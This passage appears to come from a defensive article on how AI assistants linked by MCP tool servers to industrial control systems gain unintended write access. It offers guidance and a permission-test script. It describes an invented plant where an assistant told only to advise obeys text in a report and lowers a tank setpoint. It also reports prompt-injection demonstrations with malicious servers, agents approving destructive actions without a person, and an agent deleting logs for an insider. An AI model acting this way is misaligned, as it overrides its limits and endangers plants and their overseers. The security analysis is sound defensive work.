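The most direct route is a server that enables write tools by default. Nobody has to change anything after installation, and the write tools are easy to overlook in a long list. *WinCC V8 MCP Server*, a catalogue page from PolicyLayer, which filters tool calls at a gateway, lists 38 tools for another Siemens SCADA product and classes 35 as read-only. One answer on the page says three tools can modify something and another says two, so an engineer who built a filter from it might miss one. PolicyLayer suggests limiting such tools to 10 calls an hour. This slows a runaway agent but doesn't make it advisory, and one of the two tools the page names, `wincc-write-tag-values`, appears to change several tags per call.

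A troubleshooting change can have the same result later. With jsgorana's Ignition server, for example, an installer who enabled writing to get live readings has no reason to change the setting back once the readings appear. People notice and fix settings that are too strict because they cause errors, but loose settings usually don't, so repairs tend to leave a system more open than before.

Updates and wildcards can add tools without anyone changing the assistant. The OPC Foundation's command for running its server without installing it fetches the newest preview, and Ignition's asterisk wildcard includes whatever a colleague adds to the project. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities without renewed approval. In one demonstration the agency describes, a malicious server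 presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after its second use, so an inspection on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong.

A deployment with a general tool can gain write capability without any change to its tool list. If the supplier of tank 3's machinery adds a method to the PLC next year, `CallMethod` can call it as soon as the new program is running. `execute_script` can do even more, because the model supplies the code.

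A login with more rights than the tools need is harder to notice, because the assistant behaves the same as it would with a narrower login. The extra permissions matter once another tool, or another program on the same computer, uses that login. According to the NSA, a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub had blanket access to a user's repositories, which let a compromised tool read private files and publish them in public repositories. Giving a tank assistant an engineer's password creates the same kind of extra permissions.

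Users can also add a second server to the client. The model then has the tools of both, and read-only mode on one does not restrict the other. With WinCC OA, the second server can be another copy of the first. In ETM's README, *winccoa ae js mcpserver*, clients connect to port 3000, while the manual setup for the VS Code extension, which Glama reproduces, uses port 3001 and includes `dp_set`. Because the ports differ, the two could run on the same computer, one read-only and the other able to write.

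The second server can cause a write without being connected to the plant. NSA points out that servers aren't connected to each other, but the client can share information among them. In the same demonstration, the malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to disclose WhatsApp messages from a different, trusted server. Similarly, a server that only looks up spare parts could return text that makes the model call a write tool on the tank's server.

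An advisory deployment can gain write capability indirectly through the data it stores, as when an engineer makes `TANK3_ADVICE` the source of an output point. The engineer may work in another department and not know that an assistant writes to that tag.

A read-only session on the control system blocks writes whether the write tool was introduced by a default setting, a repair, an update or a wildcard. It doesn't restrict a second server with its own login or block values that the historian forwards.

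### Six months at an invented plant

The plant in this example is invented, and so is everything that happens there. Its tool server works like mwieczorkiewicz's. The system prompt contains the same line from April to September:

```text
You are advisory only. Recommend changes to the operators, but never make them.
```

In April, an engineer installs the assistant so that operators can ask about tank 3. She turns on read-only mode, which removes `opcua_write` and leaves 14 tools. A new account on the PLC would require a visit from the machine's supplier, so she gives the tool server the operators' existing login.

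In May, the operators complain that the assistant misses short temperature peaks, because it sees the temperature only at the moment it asks. Subscriptions would fix this, but read-only mode disables them. A technician turns the mode off and, to be careful, hides `opcua_write` in the control room's client. (He could have restored only the two subscription tools, but the setting for that is further down the documentation.)

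In June, the night shift gets its own client in another office. The IT department enters the tool server's address and checks that the client can read a value. Nobody there knows about the technician's filter, which exists only in the control room's client.

The new client asks for approval before every call, including reads. In July, after a few nights of these requests, the shift leader chooses "always allow" for the whole server.

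In August, the maintenance department connects its report archive as a second, read-only server so that the assistant can look up earlier faults.

One night in September, an operator asks why tank 3 is so warm. The assistant searches the archive and finds a recent report: "New product spoils above 65. Set tank 3 to 60 before the next batch." The tank holds the usual product, which needs 75 degrees. The assistant writes 60 to the setpoint and tells the operator that it has corrected the temperature.

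| Month | Change | Can a model write with the operators' login? | Can it write with an observer login? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The engineer turns on read-only mode | No, the tool server refuses | No |
| May | The technician turns it off and hides the write tool in one client | Not from that client | No |
| June | IT sets up a client without the filter | Yes, after someone approves the call | No |
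| July | The shift leader chooses "always allow" | Yes, without approval | No |
| August | Maintenance connects its reports | Yes, and a report can now lead to a write | No |
| September | An operator asks about tank 3 | Yes, and the setpoint drops to 60 | No, the OPC UA server returns `Bad_UserAccessDenied` |

Nobody attacked this plant. The person who wrote the report was addressing a colleague, and each of the other changes solved a real problem. A range check of 55 to 80 degrees would have accepted the value.

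The read-only session would have stopped the write at the OPC UA server in September, but the plant would have had to choose that session in April. Setting it up would have required a visit from the supplier and very little else. The assistant could still have caught the temperature peaks, because an Observer may subscribe to value changes as well as read values. To undo the choice, later staff would have had to change the tool server's login or the account on the PLC, which is harder to do by accident than leaving a filter out of a new client.

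Even with the observer login, the tank would still have received the 60 if the plant had let the assistant store its recommendations in the historian and an engineer had connected them to an output point. No write would have gone through the assistant's OPC UA session.

### Installing a tool is not using it

Someone at the plant could reply that installing a tool isn't the same as using it. The night shift's assistant was able to write from June onwards but didn't do so for about three months. The operators have had the same login for years without anyone worrying about it. Removing unused permissions also takes work, and the plant may want them back if it later decides to let the assistant make small corrections.

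This has some force. No experiment has yet measured how often a model with a write tool disobeys an instruction only to advise, and current models may do so very rarely. But a plant uses its assistant many times. If a conversation leads to an unwanted write with probability p, the chance of at least one such write in n conversations is:

```text
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Suppose p, the chance of an unwanted write in a single conversation, is 1 in 10,000, and the plant has 20 conversations a day. Over 180 days that makes 3,600 conversations, and the chance of at least one unwanted write is about 30%.

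Three months without an unwanted write can't rule out a much higher rate. After 1,800 conversations without one, the usual 95% upper limit for p is about 3 divided by 1,800, or 1 in 600. At that rate, the plant should expect six unwanted writes in the next 3,600 conversations. The numbers are illustrative, and the limit is valid only if every conversation carries the same risk. The risk probably jumps when something changes, as it did when maintenance connected its reports, so the months before a change are an even poorer guide to the risk afterward.

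The comparison with the operators also leaves out who gives the orders. Unlike an operator, who uses his own judgement, an assistant with the same login acts for anyone who can put text in front of it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent install software patches and grants it broad write access to files. A malicious insider without special rights asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

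Agents also exceeded their authority in tests published in 2026. In the trials by Yao and colleagues, models filled in the confirmation that some tools require before a destructive action, without a person's approval. In Xia's laboratory tests, an agent reversed a conveyor when it should have alerted a supervisor. ASD's ACSC warns that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". None of this evidence comes from a plant where the assistant was told only to advise, so it can't be used to set a value for p. It does weaken the assumption that p is zero, which a plant makes if an instruction is its only barrier.

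A model can also cause the damage without obviously disobeying. The night shift's assistant may have treated the report as an operator's decision that it only had to carry out. In the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations that researchers published in 2025, the agents had the access they needed for ordinary work, and an attacker redirected how they used it. A more obedient model might have made those attacks easier.

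If the plant later wants corrections, it can grant write permission then, only for the nodes and values it has chosen. Granting a general permission in advance saves one configuration job but leaves every other setpoint exposed in the meantime.

### What official guidance asks about access

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies prefer a stricter arrangement than a read-only login, in which the plant sends data out of its control network so that the AI system has no persistent access into it. A tool server with an open OPC UA session has persistent access, even if the session can only read.

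For tank 3, the plant could copy the temperature and setpoint to an outside database once a minute over a one-way link. The tool server would log in only to the database, so a planted command or a forgotten setting could spoil the copy but couldn't reach the PLC. The assistant would work with values up to a minute old, and it couldn't look up a node the plant hadn't exported. For questions such as why a tank is warm, those limits seem acceptable.

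CISA's example of an advisory system has read-only access to data that the plant has already sent out. It recommends maintenance, and its recommendations can go through the plant's usual change process. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

The agencies make two further requests that would have helped the invented plant. They want the AI system to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and machines. The shared operators' login made this impossible, so anyone investigating the change in September would have started by questioning the operators. The agencies also ask for an inventory of AI components and other components that rely on them. The inventory should include an output point that takes its values from `TANK3_ADVICE`,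 provided the engineer who creates it knows where those values come from.

CISA's guidance is voluntary. For products that plants buy, it recommends contracts that specify the AI features and let the operator turn them off. That would apply to an engineering agent whose advertising doesn't make clear whether it can download programs.

The newer guidance from ASD's ACSC, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers agents in IT systems generally. It sets stricter limits on their use, under which they should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never have broad or unrestricted access. A tank assistant with an engineer's login is hard to justify by that standard.

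It also deals directly with permissions that grow over time. In one scenario, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits access to contracts and payments. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends an allowlist of tools and versions that the organisation verifies regularly, along with audits of changes to identities and privileges. It also advises separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

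Versions matter as much as names, because an allowlist that permits `opcua-mcp` without a version number would accept kukapay's program, mwieczorkiewicz's program and every future release of either.

The NSA asks organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP servers and tools, with versions and known problems. It also recommends scanning the local network for servers that nobody authorised or that accept connections without a login. Because a server can change its port, the agency advises comparing each scan with earlier ones. Such a scan could find a second copy of a WinCC OA server that a developer installed through an editor.

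Other recent guidance covers control systems as a whole. It promotes "zero trust", an approach that gives users and programs no automatic access just because they are inside the plant's network. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, reports that an April guide prioritises access controls and dividing the network into zones with defined connections between them. The NSA followed on 8 October with a document mainly for defence networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the agency lists AI integration among the developments that create new risks and openings for attack.

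Old equipment limits how far a plant can follow this advice. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the agency acknowledges that older or specialised equipment may not support the security controls common in office systems. If a controller accepts writes without a login, for example, the plant would have to put the check in front of the controller, perhaps in a gateway that passes only read requests from the assistant.

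### A check that the assistant can only read

A plant can turn these recommendations into a check that takes an engineer perhaps an hour. The engineer first requests the tool list from every server in every client that can reach the plant, and saves each list with the server's version. The engineer then compares the lists with those from the previous check to find added tools and changed descriptions. In the invented plant, this step would have revealed `opcua_write` in the night shift's client in June.

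The next step is to check the session's rights in the plant's own systems rather than in the tool server's settings. On an OPC UA server, an administrator can look up the login's roles and their permissions on the setpoints, methods and stored history. On a Siemens controller with ThinkPLC-MCP, `Api-GetPermissions` lists what the account may do. With PI, the engineer checks the account's permissions on points and on the equipment description. Where the assistant has no login of its own, as with ETM's server, only the tool list restricts it.

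The permissions shown on a screen can be out of date or wrong, so the engineer then attempts a write to a test node, a variable that no program or person uses. The node must have exactly the same permissions as a real setpoint. If its permissions are stricter, a refused write doesn't show that the setpoints are protected. On a PLC, creating the node usually requires a program change, which can wait for the next planned download.

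The engineer should make the attempt in an ordinary OPC UA client, using the assistant's login. A write through the tool server would test the tool filter as well, and a missing tool would hide the fact that the session can write. In simplified form, the test needs only a few lines:

```python
node = client.get_node("ns=2;s=AI_WRITE_TEST")
old = node.get_value()
try:
    node.set_value(old + 1.0)
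    print("This login can write")
except Exception as error:
    print(error)
```

The error code matters, because a write can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with permissions:

| Result with the assistant's login | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The write succeeds | The session can write, whatever the tool list contains |
| `Bad_UserAccessDenied` | The session may not write to this node |
| `Bad_NotWritable` | The node refuses everyone, so the test needs another node |
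| An error about the data type | The server may not have checked permissions, so the engineer should repeat the test with the right type |
| No connection | The test shows nothing about permissions |

Repeating the write with the operators' login checks that the test itself works. This second write should succeed. If it also fails, the problem is in the node or the script.

OPC UA has separate permissions for writing values, calling methods and updating history, so a refused write doesn't show that the other two are blocked. The engineer can test them by trying to call a harmless method, if the plant has one, and by trying to store a value in an unused point, if it has a historian. If the assistant has permission to store recommendations, the engineer also needs to find out which programs read them, starting with the historian's output points.

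Finally, the engineer calls the write tool by name through the tool server, even if the tool isn't in the list. With a read-only session, this call should fail even if the tool server lets it through. If the session can write and only the tool server blocks the call, the plant has one barrier, which the next repair or update may remove.

The check goes out of date when the system changes, so the plant should repeat it after an update to the tool server or client, a new server in a client, a new login, a download to the PLC, a change to an Ignition project that supplies tools, or a new output point in the historian. It's also worth running the write test on a schedule, because whoever makes a change may not know about the check. A script can run the test every night and raise an alarm if the write succeeds. The refused writes will appear in the plant's security logs, so whoever monitors those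 logs needs to know to expect them.

At the invented plant, the write test would have succeeded on the first day, in April, even though the tool list contained nothing that could write. If a later test succeeds where earlier ones failed, the engineer should first withdraw the permission and then search the control system's log for writes made since the last failed test. The assistant's writes are easy to pick out only if it has its own login, because under the operators' login they look the same as everyone else's.
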